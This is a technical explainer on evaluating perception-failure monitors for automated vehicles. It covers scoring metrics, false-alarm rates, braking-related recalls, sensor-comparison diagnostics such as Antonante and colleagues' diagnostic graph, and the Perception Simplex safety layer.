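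Braking could have prevented 309 of the collisions. One monitor, which measures how hard the car's controller is working to stay clear of other vehicles, gave a timely alarm in 213 of them (69%). A set of 15 detectors based on distance and closing speed did so in 146 (47%), and together the two gave timely alarms in 231 (75%). In each of the other 78 collisions an alarm sounded late, typically by about 0.05 seconds, so counting late alarms would have raised the combined score to 100%.

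The ranking of the two also depended on how much warning time was required. The controller-based monitor caught more collisions when the requirement was below about 0.45 seconds, but the distance-based set did better beyond about half a second. A developer who needs more warning, because the brakes are slow or a human driver must be alerted, might reasonably choose the distance-based set despite its lower headline score.

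Chahine and colleagues then reran the 85 collisions that only the controller-based monitor had caught in time, with full braking from the moment of the alarm. The car avoided 82 of them. The researchers note that they have not yet run the matching control, which would apply the same braking at times when no alarm had sounded. The control is important in crossing traffic because braking at almost any moment changes which vehicle reaches the crossing point first, so the car might have avoided some of the 82 collisions without a well-timed alarm.

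### Precision, recall and the definition of failure

Recall is the share of dangerous failures for which the monitor raises an alarm. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. A monitor that catches 8 of 10 dangerous failures and raises 32 false alarms has a recall of 80% and a precision of 20%.

Researchers also use the same two words to describe the perception software, which can cause confusion. A detector's recall is the share of real objects that it reports. If the detector overlooks a pedestrian, that counts as a miss for the detector, but it counts as a miss for the monitor only if the monitor raises no alarm.

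The number of misses and false alarms depends on what counts as a failure. Kaul and colleagues examined detection errors in two public sets of driving recordings and found that 65% to 93% fell below their thresholds for a safety-critical error. A monitor that reports all of these detection errors and nothing else has perfect precision if every error counts as a failure, but most of its alarms are false if only safety-critical errors count.

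Kaul and colleagues separate dangerous errors from harmless ones by rearranging the stopping condition to calculate the deceleration the car would need, which for a stationary object is *v*²/(2(*d* − *vL*)). They score a missed object by the hardest braking it would have required at any moment. In one recording, the software missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, but the braking required never exceeded 2.4 metres per second squared, well within what a car can do. They score an invented object by the speed the car would lose in responding to it. One such object lasted 19 seconds and never required hard braking, but the car would have lost about 26 km/h in total.

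A poor definition of failure can also make a monitor look better than it is. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested several definitions, including a planned heading that was off by more than 10 degrees. Such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a predictor that used only the driving command scored 0.795 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The monitors' high overall scores also came mostly from telling turns from straight driving, and every monitor performed close to chance among sharply curved paths. The same could happen in crash recreation if all the crashes happened at night and all the uneventful drives in daylight, because a monitor that reacted only to darkness would appear to work.

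### Scoring frames or events

Perception software usually processes ten or more frames a second. Engineers can score a monitor on every frame, or treat the whole failure as one event and check whether the monitor raised a usable alarm at any point.

*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) describes a crash for which the two methods give very different results. The paper's tool, SimsV, adds, moves and removes objects in a simulated street to find scenes that Apollo's perception handles badly. In one scene, Apollo detected a pedestrian and planned a path that accounted for them. It then stopped detecting the pedestrian for a few frames and planned a new path as if nobody were there. Over the four seconds before the crash, Apollo detected the pedestrian in 45.45% of frames. The rate rose to 100% about half a second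 before impact, and Apollo braked, but too late.

At ten frames a second, the pedestrian was missing from roughly 22 of 40 frames. A monitor that flagged only one of those frames, three seconds before impact, would have a per-frame recall below 5%, but the car could avoid the crash by braking on that alarm. A monitor that flagged five of them, all in the last 1.5 seconds, would have a per-frame recall of about 23%, but its first alarm might come too late.

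The detection rate also doesn't show how long each gap in detection lasts. A detector that loses a pedestrian in every other frame has a rate of 50%, and so does one that loses the pedestrian for two straight seconds out of four. Tracking software can often bridge the short gaps but not the long one. Engineers who recreate such a crash should report the longest gap as well as the average detection rate.

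In the last half second, Apollo's perception was correct again, although the crash was already unavoidable. A perception monitor that stopped its alarm at that point would be correct about perception, but a test that labels every frame shortly before a collision as unsafe would count the missing alarm as an error.

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) use that kind of label, counting a frame as unsafe if a collision follows within three seconds. They ran Apollo in CARLA and set every monitor to raise false alarms on about 5% of safe frames. This table gives their results for a motorway scenario in which other vehicles cut in. SelfOracle looks for unusual camera images, while FusionMonitor, their own design, combines signals from all parts of the driving stack.

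| Scoring rule | SelfOracle | FusionMonitor |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe frames flagged | 30.6% | 47.0% |
| Crashes caught, if one warning is enough | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| Crashes caught, if ten warnings in a row are needed | 12.0% | 34.7% |

SelfOracle wins under one rule and loses under the other two. Its 97.3% is also weak evidence of how well it works, because random alarms would score nearly as high. Crashes in this test had about 59 unsafe frames on average, and a device that raised alarms at random on 5% of frames would sound at least once in 59 frames about 95% of the time. SelfOracle's alarms are not random, but this rule barely separates them from alarms that are.

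Requiring several warnings in a row removes many chance alarms but delays the real ones. At 20 frames a second, waiting for ten warnings takes half a second, in which a car moving at 17.9 metres per second travels about 9 metres. With three warnings required, the average lead time in the motorway scenario was 2.31 seconds for FusionMonitor and 1.10 seconds for SelfOracle, counting only the crashes each monitor caught. Because of the three-second limit, neither could score the 3.8 seconds that the driver in the earlier example needed. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that three seconds does not guarantee enough time to intervene.

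### Why most alarms can be false

Dangerous perception failures are rare, so even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one failure occurs every 100,000 km, and a monitor catches all of them but also raises one false alarm every 1,000 km. Over 100,000 km it raises 101 alarms, of which 100 are false. Its recall is 100% and its precision is about 1%.

Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would get 15 false alarms a year and a real one about every seven years. By then, the driver might well have learned to ignore the sound. For half the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to be a hundred times rarer, or one every 100,000 km.

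One false alarm per 1,000 km is already far lower than the rates in most experiments. At 50 km/h, 1,000 km takes 20 hours, or 720,000 frames at ten frames a second. At the stricter of Cheng and colleagues' two settings, a monitor wrongly flags 1% of safe frames, which would be about 7,200 frames over that distance. Even if these came in runs of ten, the monitor would raise 720 false alarms.

Precision therefore varies with the share of dangerous scenes in a test, as Xiong and colleagues' results also showed. In Cheng and colleagues' motorway scenario, 2.7% of frames were unsafe, and FusionMonitor's precision was 20.4% at the 5% setting. At an unprotected intersection, 8.7% of frames were unsafe, and its precision was 56.3%. If the intersection had had the same share of unsafe frames as the motorway, FusionMonitor's precision there would have been a little under 30%, so most of the difference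 came from the share of unsafe frames.

Engineers can avoid this problem by measuring false alarms per kilometre or per hour of ordinary driving. But to show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 km, they would need to drive about 3,000 km without a false alarm.

A monitor with a precision of 1% can still be useful, because missed failures and false alarms do different amounts of harm. If each real alarm prevents a serious crash and comes with 100 false ones, the monitor does more good than harm as long as fewer than one in 100 false alarms causes an equally serious crash. How often false alarms cause crashes depends on what the car does after an alarm.

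### Harm from needless braking

Ferreira and colleagues describe a direct way to measure this harm in simulation. Engineers run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous behaviour it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. The comparison is fair only if the scenarios include traffic behind the car that reacts realistically.

Investigations of cars on the road give a rough idea of the risk from false alarms. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports on 7,632 occasions when Cruise's software braked hard. NHTSA found that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. That is about one crash for every 760 hard-braking events, so 100 false alarms that each caused hard braking would contribute to about 0.13 crashes. But the 7,632 events include appropriate braking, so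 the rate for needless braking alone could differ. Cruise recalled its software, although Insurance Journal (2024) reports that the company disagreed that a recall was necessary.

Zoox had a similar problem on a smaller scale. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to the vehicles' hard braking. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. NHTSA's recall notice (2025) mentions braking when a motorcyclist came up quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk.

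Tesla's "phantom braking" appears to have done much less damage. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers reports involving about 25,900 cars that slowed for no apparent reason while driver assistance was on. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case without requiring any action, though it said this did not rule out a defect. The cars typically slowed by 16 to 32 km/h over one to three seconds, and drivers usually overrode the system by pressing the accelerator, which nobody could do in a driverless taxi.

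The US emergency-braking standard limits how hard a system may brake needlessly. In a set test, such as an approach to a steel plate covering part of the road, the system must not add 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to the driver's own braking. The standard does not limit how often false alarms occur in ordinary traffic. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the standard for major manufacturers until 2031 and asked for data on false braking and its risks.

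A false alarm can also cause a crash without any braking. On 28 October 2021, a Pony.ai test car, which NHTSA describes as operating in driverless mode, hit a street sign on a median in Fremont, California. Pony.ai's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), confirms that the crash followed a false positive from a diagnostic check. The check compared location data, and a tiny rounding error made it report a mismatch in the car's position. It shut down the driving system while the car was moving, and less than 2.5 seconds later the car's momentum carried it into the sign. Nobody was hurt, but California suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

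The check was part of the planning system, not a perception monitor, but the same thing could happen with a perception monitor. Precision would count the event as one false alarm, the same as an unnecessary beep, even though the system's response caused a crash. If the interval was close to 2.5 seconds, a controlled stop would probably have prevented the collision at ordinary city speeds. The filing describes a fix for the rounding error but does not mention any change to the shutdown.

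### What a test report must state

A reader can judge a claim that a monitor caught a recreated crash only if the report states:

- what counted as a dangerous failure and what counted as a false alarm
- whether the scores refer to frames or events, and how many warnings in a row made an alarm
- the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle when the alarm sounded
- who or what was supposed to respond, with the assumed delay and deceleration
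- whether the car avoided the obstacle and, if not, its impact speed with and without the alarm
- how many alarms came too late, listed separately from failures that produced no alarm
- the alarm threshold, and whether the engineers fixed it before running the crash (Chahine and colleagues set theirs on 500 separate scenarios and gave both monitors the same false-alarm limit)
- the number of false alarms at that threshold, and the kilometres of ordinary driving behind the figure
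- what the car did after a false alarm, and whether the test included traffic behind it
- the number of different crashes and of repeated runs, with a confidence interval for any percentage

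## Monitors that compare detectors with one another

Suppose a car's radar reports an obstacle 60 metres ahead while its camera reports nothing there. If both sensors cover that part of the road, either the camera has missed a real object or the radar has reported one that isn't there. A monitor that compares the two reports can raise an alarm without knowing the ground truth or which sensor is at fault.

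Deciding which sensor is at fault takes more evidence. If the lidar also reports the obstacle, the camera is more likely to have missed it than two sensors are to have falsely detected an object in the same place. Antonante and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general method in a 2022 paper. They distinguish fault detection (establishing that something is wrong) from fault identification (finding the part responsible). Detection is enough to raise an alarm, but identification can help the car choose a response and help investigators after a crash.

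### The diagnostic graph

The method describes a perception system as a set of modules, each of which produces an output. The system in the experiment had four modules: a camera detector, a lidar detector, a radar detector and a sensor fusion module that merges the three detectors' results. Each module outputs a list of obstacles.

Each output can fail in three ways: it can miss or invent an obstacle (misdetection), put one in the wrong place (misposition) or give it the wrong type (misclassification). Each module also has one failure mode of its own, which for the camera and lidar networks is an input unlike their training data. These add up to 16 failure modes for the whole system.

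A diagnostic test compares two outputs. Four outputs form six pairs, and three tests for each pair make 18 tests. They follow simple rules:

- The misdetection test fails if the two lists contain different numbers of obstacles.
- The misposition test fails if the two lists place the same obstacle at least 2.5 metres apart.
- The misclassification test fails if the two lists give the same obstacle different types.

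The tests cover only obstacles that both sensors could detect and that are within 5 metres of a drivable lane. The software matches obstacles across the two lists by choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance between paired entries.

Counting obstacles is a crude check. If the camera misses a truck but detects a nonexistent car farther along the road, the count is still correct. The software would then pair the real truck with the nonexistent car, and the misposition test would probably fail instead of the count test, so the monitor would raise an alarm but report the wrong kind of fault.

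The diagnostic graph links each test to the failure modes that could make it fail. It also links each module to its output, because a module must have failed if its output is wrong. The graph doesn't describe how the detectors work internally, so the same method can cover both neural networks and conventional software.

### Finding the faulty part

If the camera misses a van that appears on the other three lists, the three misdetection tests that involve the camera fail and the other three pass. Antonante and colleagues tried three ways of inferring the cause from such a pattern.

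One method finds the smallest set of faults that could explain the failed tests. A faulty camera list would explain all three failures. If the camera were right, the lidar, radar and fused lists would all have to be wrong, so the method identifies the camera as faulty. But the tests would give the same results if a real van were present and only the camera had detected it. The alarm would still be useful, but the method would wrongly attribute it to the camera.

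A factor graph uses probabilities instead of counting faults. Each test has a probability *d* of responding to a fault that is present and a probability *a* of raising a false alarm for a fault that is absent. In the paper's main model, the probability that a test passes is the product of (1 − *d*) for every fault present and (1 − *a*) for every fault absent. If *d* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.05, a test that covers two possible faults fails 90.5% of the time when one of them is present and 9.75% of the time when neither is. The software learns the probabilities from labelled examples, then searches for the combination of faults that best fits all the test results, so it can dismiss a single failed test as a false alarm.

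This formula is inaccurate for some double faults. If two detectors miss the same van, their lists match and the test passes, but the formula gives the test a 99% chance of failing when both faults are present.

The third method is a graph neural network, which learns from examples how test results relate to faults. It represents each failure mode and test result as a point in a network, repeatedly passes numerical messages between connected points, and predicts which faults are present.

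### Diagnosability

Some patterns of test results have more than one possible cause, so no inference method can always identify the faults from them. Diagnosability measures this limit. A system is κ-diagnosable if its test results always identify the faults correctly when there are at most κ of them.

For example, a system with only a camera, a lidar and sensor fusion could have two tests, one comparing the camera with the lidar and one comparing the camera with the fused list. We assume that each part is either right or wrong, and that a test fails whenever at least one part it compares is wrong.

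| What is wrong | Camera–lidar test | Camera–fusion test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass | Pass |
| Lidar | Fail | Pass |
| Fusion | Pass | Fail |
| Camera | Fail | Fail |
| Lidar and fusion | Fail | Fail |

Each single fault produces a different pattern of test results, so the tests can identify any one fault. They cannot identify two, because simultaneous faults in the lidar and fusion produce the same pattern as a fault in the camera. The system is therefore 1-diagnosable. A third test, between the lidar and fusion, would distinguish those two cases, but any two faults would then make all three tests fail, so the tests could still identify only one fault.

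For the graph with 18 tests, the limit is five failure modes if a test always fails when anything it covers is faulty, three if a test may pass when everything it covers is faulty, and zero if a test may pass when anything it covers is faulty. The smallest-explanation method in the experiment made the last assumption, so it had no guarantee. The limits count failure modes rather than sensors, so a camera that misses a van counts as two, one in the module and one in its output.

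Comparing outputs over time adds checks and can't lower the number of faults that can be reliably identified. In an earlier system called PerSyS, Antonante and colleagues used this approach to check a car's estimate of its position. They corrupted the GPS readings for a fraction of a second, which made both the GPS and the position estimate wrong. These two faults were one more than the graph could reliably identify. PerSyS detected a problem in every test but named both faulty parts in only 46% of them, compared with none when it didn't compare outputs over time.

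### Results with Apollo

For the 2022 experiment, Antonante and colleagues connected version 7 of Apollo to the LGSVL simulator and drove a simulated Lincoln MKZ through ten difficult scenarios. One was the overturned truck from Taiwan. In another, the car ahead changed lanes to avoid a stationary vehicle, leaving the Lincoln little time to react, as may have happened in the later Ford crash in Philadelphia. Other scenarios involved a hidden pedestrian, a cyclist and two turkeys.

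The monitor ran its tests every 0.3 seconds, and the simulator's ground truth showed which faults were present. This produced 1,650 samples, of which 1,320 were for training, 165 for validation and 165 for testing.

The researchers compared their methods with two baselines. When a test fails, the simple baseline assumes that every fault the test covers is present. The ranked baseline attributes the failure to whichever part the designer considers less reliable, with radar ranked most reliable and the camera least. This table shows the percentage of correct answers, with GraphSAGE representing the four graph neural networks.

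| Method | Identifying faults: all | Outputs only | Modules only | Detecting that a fault exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.30 | 96.72 | 83.03 | 76.67 |
| GraphSAGE | 92.84 | 96.46 | 81.97 | 76.67 |
| Ranked baseline | 92.39 | 94.65 | 85.61 | 89.09 |
| Smallest explanation | 91.06 | 93.69 | 83.18 | 89.09 |
| Simple baseline | 84.85 | 89.09 | 72.12 | 89.09 |

The factor graph was the most accurate at identifying faults, but accuracy makes the results look better than they are because most failure modes were inactive most of the time. The test set contained 165 samples with 12 output failure modes each, or 1,980 yes-or-no answers. A monitor that never reported an output fault would have been right on 92.6% of them. The factor graph was clearly better, at 96.72%, but it still missed a third of the faults. Its reported precision of 85.22% and recall of 67.12%, together with its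 accuracy on outputs, correspond to 98 of 146 real faults identified and 17 false reports.

For detecting that any fault existed, the factor graph scored 76.67%, well below the simple baseline's 89.09%. Antonante and colleagues explain that the factor graph sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm, while the baseline reports a fault whenever any test fails. However, the factor graph's overall score averages 88.48% for outputs and 64.85% for modules. On outputs, it was correct on 146 of the 165 samples, and the baseline was correct on 147. Outputs matter more for an alarm because the rest of the driving stack acts on them. The two methods therefore did about equally well at the task that a recreated crash tests, and the researchers conclude that a simple baseline is enough for detection.

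The test samples came from the same ten scenarios as the training samples. If the researchers split the samples at random, many test samples would have had a near-copy in the training set, recorded 0.3 seconds earlier or later. The scores would then measure how well the monitor recognises familiar situations rather than how well it handles a new crash.

This overlap would also weaken the paper's statistical guarantee. The guarantee states that, with probability 1 − δ, the average number of mistakes per sample in future use will exceed the measured average by no more than

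*N* √(ln(2/δ) / 2*W*)

where *N* is the number of failure modes and *W* is the number of samples. With 16 failure modes, 165 samples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.7 mistakes per sample. But the formula assumes that the samples are independent, and neighbouring moments of one drive are not.

### The overturned truck

The 2022 paper shows the result for the Taiwan scenario only as a picture, in which colours along the car's path mark where the monitor detected a fault. It gives no lead time, number of collisions or false-alarm rate for the scenario.

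The earlier paper on PerSyS gives figures for its own version of the truck scenario, which Antonante and colleagues tested at noon in clear weather, in rain and fog, at night, and with other traffic. Each condition had ten runs, five with the truck and five without. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 70% of the runs that included it, which led to 14 collisions. The average time from failure to impact ranged from 3.65 seconds at night to 4.17 seconds at noon. PerSyS rated a disagreement as severe if it concerned an obstacle in the car's own lane.

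The paper reports that PerSyS would have prevented nearly all the collisions, but it does not give the number. Its percentages for correct and false severe alarms add up to 100% in each condition, so they appear to be shares of alarms rather than of crashes. If so, between 91.5% and 100% of severe alarms came within 20 seconds before a collision. False severe alarms were most common in rain, when Apollo sometimes detected the wet road as an obstacle. Less severe alarms, mostly about objects beside the road or in other lanes, were far more frequent.

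In one noon run, the fused list included the truck even though the camera had missed it. PerSyS still raised a severe alarm because the camera's output conflicted with that of the other sensors. If fusion had corrected the error, the car had adequate information about the road and the alarm was arguably false. A monitor that compares individual detectors will raise many alarms like this, since fusion is designed to tolerate mistakes by one sensor.

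The tests reproduced the scene in Taiwan but not the Tesla's failure. They ran Apollo's software on a simulated street called Borregas Avenue, in a car with lidar, which the Tesla did not have. The speed also differed. PerSyS's position tests used the same scenarios with a default cruising speed of 40 km/h. If the truck tests also used that speed, an alarm 4 seconds before impact would have come about 45 metres from the truck. At the Tesla's reported 110 km/h, a car covers that distance in 1.5 seconds, but automatic braking would need about 2.4 seconds.

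### The deer

The most detailed result in the 2022 paper comes from an extra scenario, in which a deer crosses a straight road in front of the car. The researchers kept this scenario out of training and testing, so it is a fairer test of the monitor, but it does not match any of the reported crashes.

The radar detected the deer first. The camera did not detect it, although the deer was within its view, so the test comparing the two failed. The monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision and correctly identified a missed detection by the camera. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second (about 30 km/h) and could brake at 6 metres per second squared, so it needed 1.4 seconds to stop.

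That figure is how long the braking lasts. The required lead time is shorter, about 0.7 seconds plus the response delay, so even a driver who took 2.5 seconds to respond would have had time to stop.

The alarm would leave less margin for stopping at higher speeds. At a constant 8.43 metres per second, a car covers about 61 metres in 7.19 seconds. With the same braking and a 0.2-second delay, a car could stop within that distance from about 93 km/h. The cars in the Taiwan and Philadelphia crashes were travelling faster than that.

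The alarm also stopped for a short time. As the car approached, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar and camera both missed it, so their lists agreed and every test passed. The alarm resumed when the deer came back into the radar's view. During that gap, a car that released the brakes as soon as the alarm stopped might accelerate towards the deer. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test would take into account that an obstacle is unlikely to have disappeared just because it left one sensor's view.

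The researchers repeated the scenario ten times in different light and weather. On average, the alarm came 7.54 seconds before the collision. The car's average speed was 6.16 metres per second, from which it needed 1.03 seconds to stop. The monitor raised no false alarms, but the ten runs were short drives towards a deer, with very little ordinary driving in which false alarms could occur.

### When every sensor misses the obstacle

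The gap in the deer alarm shows the main weakness of comparing detectors, which is that agreement is only reassuring if the detectors tend to make different mistakes.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives an optimistic estimate of the benefit of using two independent sensing systems. If each fails with probability *p*, both fail together with probability *p*². By that calculation, two systems that are each as good as a human driver would together be 50,000 times better than a human driver.

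There is evidence that separately built neural networks do not fail independently. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks on simple image-recognition tasks, such as classifying handwritten characters. Even when the networks had different training data, designs and starting values, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always fail together. Special training could remove the correlation but made the individual networks worse.

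A correlation of this size would make comparing detectors much less useful. If two detectors each miss a fraction *p* of obstacles and their errors have correlation ρ, the fraction they both miss is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). Suppose each misses 1% of obstacles. If their errors are independent, they both miss one obstacle in 10,000, and comparing them exposes 99% of the camera's misses. If the correlation is 0.6, they both miss about 60 in 10,000, and comparing them exposes only about 40%.

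Errors from a camera and a lidar should be less correlated than errors from two networks that process the same image. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by giving each network a different flat view of a three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation more than training the networks separately did, but the errors were still not independent. These were small academic tasks, so the figures are not estimates for cars, but they show that developers have to measure independence rather than assume it.

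Several causes can affect more than one sensor. Fog degrades both camera images and lidar scans. Two networks trained on similar data can both fail on an unusual object, such as a deer or an overturned truck, which may be rare in the training data for both cameras and lidar. Software can also remove a disagreement between sensors before the monitor can detect it, for instance by discarding radar signals from stationary objects, as Ford's adaptive cruise control does at high speed.

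The alarm depended on the radar in the deer scenario. It also depended on the radar in the night-time example from the PerSyS tests, in which the radar's detections disagreed with those of the other modules. If the simulated radar reported stationary objects better than a real car's radar does, the truck results overstate how well the monitor would work on the road.

The choice of test can hide the problem. An engineer who deletes a van from only the camera's list creates the disagreement that the monitor is designed to detect. A fair test would also include faults that affect several sensors at once, but Possenti and colleagues found that earlier fault-injection work covers them only marginally.

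### Checks over time and against physics

A monitor can also compare a detector's current output with its earlier output, which needs only one sensor. Real objects do not vanish, jump sideways or turn from a cyclist into a lorry, so any of these changes suggests an error.

*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) provides a tool for writing such checks as formal rules. One rule requires that any object detected with more than 80% confidence, and not near the edge of the image, was also detected in the previous frame with more than 70% confidence. Another requires an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%.

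The first rule checks backwards in time, so it raises an alarm when an object reappears, not when it vanishes. If a pedestrian disappeared from the list two seconds before impact and came back 1.5 seconds later, the alarm would come only half a second before impact. The rule would also raise an alarm whenever a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked van, even if the detector had made no mistake.

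Rules about an object's type could be more useful for a crash like the one in Tempe. Antonante and colleagues quote a rule from earlier research that an object the detector confidently classifies as a cyclist must keep that label for the next five frames. A similar rule for vehicles might have flagged the changing labels in Tempe, depending on the confidence Uber's software assigned to each.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran their tool in CARLA on one scene with a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset and another with a partly hidden pedestrian who suddenly steps into the road. The checks took about half a millisecond per frame with ten objects. They did not report how many detection errors the rules caught or how many false alarms they raised, so the experiment shows that the tool is fast enough but not that it would catch the errors that lead to a crash.

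*Failing to Learn* (2017), an early study of checks over time, points out that they cannot flag an object that the detector never detects. If a van is missing from every frame, there is no inconsistency between frames to flag.

*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) combines a comparison against lidar with a check on how objects move over time. The monitor divides the area around the car into cells half a metre wide and uses the lidar points to find which cells are occupied. An occupied cell that no reported object covers suggests the perception system missed an object, and a reported object with no occupied cells suggests it reported one that isn't there. The motion check predicts each object's next position from its previous motion. It raises an alarm if the object is too far from that position or would have had to accelerate, brake or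 turn impossibly hard.

The researchers tested the monitor in CARLA by inserting position and speed errors into the true list of objects. It detected position errors of more than 0.7 metres with precision and recall both above 90%, and did similarly well on position errors in real lidar data from nuScenes. It also detected brief speed errors of more than 2 metres per second. But it reliably detected constant speed errors only above 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h), twice the size the researchers considered dangerous. The perception system could therefore report a stopped van as moving away at 15 km/h without setting off an alarm.

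These tests inserted errors into the object list but left the lidar data intact, so they did not cover a cause that affected both. They also did not cover missed objects, which the team had studied earlier with a more demanding version of the monitor. The main achievement was efficiency, as each of the two checks took less than 20 milliseconds on a modest processor of a type that can meet automotive safety requirements.

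### Later systems

Some recent monitors replace handwritten rules with learned ones. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) learns rules that people can read and check, and uses them to recognise conditions in which perception is unreliable. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) looks for unusual patterns in each object's position, speed and direction over time.

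Other monitors compare sensors more precisely. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) takes a vehicle that the perception software has reported, calculates the radar signal it should produce and compares that with the measured signal. This can show that a reported vehicle doesn't exist or is in the wrong place, but it would not reveal a missed vehicle, because the calculation needs a reported one.

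*TRIM* (2026) notes that adding sensors purely for monitoring is not always cost-effective in production cars. A monitor that uses only the existing sensors avoids this expense but has fewer independent sources to compare.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) tested a comparison monitor on a real Volkswagen ID.3. The monitor compares the objects detected by the camera with those detected by the lidar, but only inside a zone around the car that grows with speed, which should reduce alarms about distant or irrelevant objects. In a car park, the researchers put a box with a picture of a car on it in the Volkswagen's path. The camera software classified the box as a truck, while the lidar software did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. This was a demonstration, and the paper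 reports no detection or false-alarm rates.

The full design would use several detectors and exclude any that disagreed with the majority. This protects the car against one faulty detector, but it could be dangerous when most of them make the same mistake. In the deer scenario, only the radar detected the animal, and a majority vote could have discarded that detection.

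## Monitors built on a second, simpler obstacle detector

When two detectors disagree, comparing their outputs doesn't reliably show which one is right. Engineers can decide in advance which to trust by making one detector so simple that they can work out mathematically when it will detect an obstacle. If that detector reports something in the car's path and the main software does not, the car brakes.

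Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2024) built Perception Simplex, a system in which ordinary software drives the car and a separate safety layer with a simple obstacle detector can override it by braking. The name comes from Simplex, an older design for control systems that pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that takes over when necessary.

### The four crashes behind the design

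Bansal and colleagues first surveyed fatal crashes that involved automated driving or driver assistance. Four had public investigation reports. In the three Tesla crashes, at Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach, the car did not detect an object in its path. In Tempe, Uber's software disregarded a pedestrian after reclassifying her. They concluded that failing to detect that an obstacle exists is the most common fault in such crashes, and that the fatal crashes without public reports seem to follow the same pattern.

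Four crashes are too few to establish how common a fault is, and the survey describes what each system did, not necessarily what caused the crash. The Tempe crash also fits the pattern poorly. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by the same team, attributes it to "low confidence, unstable classifications" rather than to a missed object.

### Checking only whether something is there

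The simple detector does not identify objects. Avoiding every obstacle is the same as staying out of all occupied space, so the safety layer does not need to classify obstacles or separate one from the next. The main software must still do both to predict how road users will move.

The researchers dropped other requirements. An obstacle's height matters only if the car could pass underneath it, and the detector can ignore anything completely hidden behind an obstacle it has already found. Underestimating an obstacle's distance may cause needless braking, but overestimating it could cause a crash, so they limited overestimates to 10 cm plus 5%.

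For the detector itself they chose Depth Clustering, an existing lidar algorithm. A lidar has a stack of lasers at different angles, so in each direction it measures a column of points from the road upwards. The algorithm assumes that the lowest point is on the ground and calculates the slope from each point to the next:

α = arctan(Δ*z* / Δ*x*)

Here Δ*z* is the difference in height and Δ*x* is the difference in horizontal distance. The slope is close to 0° along a flat road and close to 90° up the back of a van. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one point to the next, the algorithm counts the new point and every point above it in the column as part of an obstacle.

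These calculations are simple enough that the researchers can work out which obstacles the algorithm must detect. The laser beams spread apart with distance, so a low object can fall between two of them. The algorithm always detects an upright obstacle hit by two beams, but it detects one hit by a single beam only if the point is high enough to exceed the 10° threshold. The minimum detectable height therefore tends to rise with distance, and the researchers draw a straight line above all the calculated values. In this "detectability model", the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if *y* ≥ *ax* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. For the 64-beam lidar used in Waymo's public recordings, the calculated minimum height stays below 0.5 metres out to the sensor's full range of 75 metres.

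The model applies only under three conditions. The laser light must return strongly enough for the sensor to record it, which rules out dense fog and surfaces that are extremely dark, reflective or transparent. The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam, which for Waymo's lidar means at least 17 cm at 75 metres. A chain across a driveway could easily escape detection because it is thinner than the vertical gap between beams. The lidar must also record some ground in front of the obstacle, so the model does not cover anything within 6.7 metres of Waymo's sensor.

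### The decision rule

Whenever either detector updates its list, the safety layer goes through the obstacles that the simple detector has found:

1. If the main software has also reported the obstacle, the safety layer moves on to the next one.
2. If not, it checks whether the obstacle could collide with the car before the car can stop.
3. If a collision is possible, it applies the brakes.

For the second step, the safety layer calculates everywhere the obstacle could be, given its position, speed and maximum acceleration. It compares that area with the car's planned path over the time the car needs to stop. If the layer can't measure the obstacle's speed reliably, it has to assume a high one, which leads to more braking.

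The rule works in only one direction. If the main software reports an object that the simple detector does not, the safety layer does nothing, so it cannot stop the car from braking for an obstacle that isn't there.

The safety layer also releases the brakes as soon as the main software detects the obstacle. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps in front of the car. If the main software has detected the deer, the safety layer does not override it, even if the car then hits the animal, because swerving into other traffic might be worse. This rule could cause trouble when detection is intermittent. In the simulated crash that Pham and colleagues described, Apollo repeatedly stopped detecting a pedestrian and then detected them again, so the emergency brakes would have come on and off each time.

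### The speed at which the guarantee holds

The safety layer can prevent a crash only if the car can stop within the distance at which the simple detector is certain to find the obstacle. The design therefore also limits the car's speed. If *D* is that distance minus a safety margin, *L* is the delay before braking and *a* is now the car's deceleration, the highest safe speed *v* satisfies the stopping formula:

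*D* = *vL* + *v*²/(2*a*)

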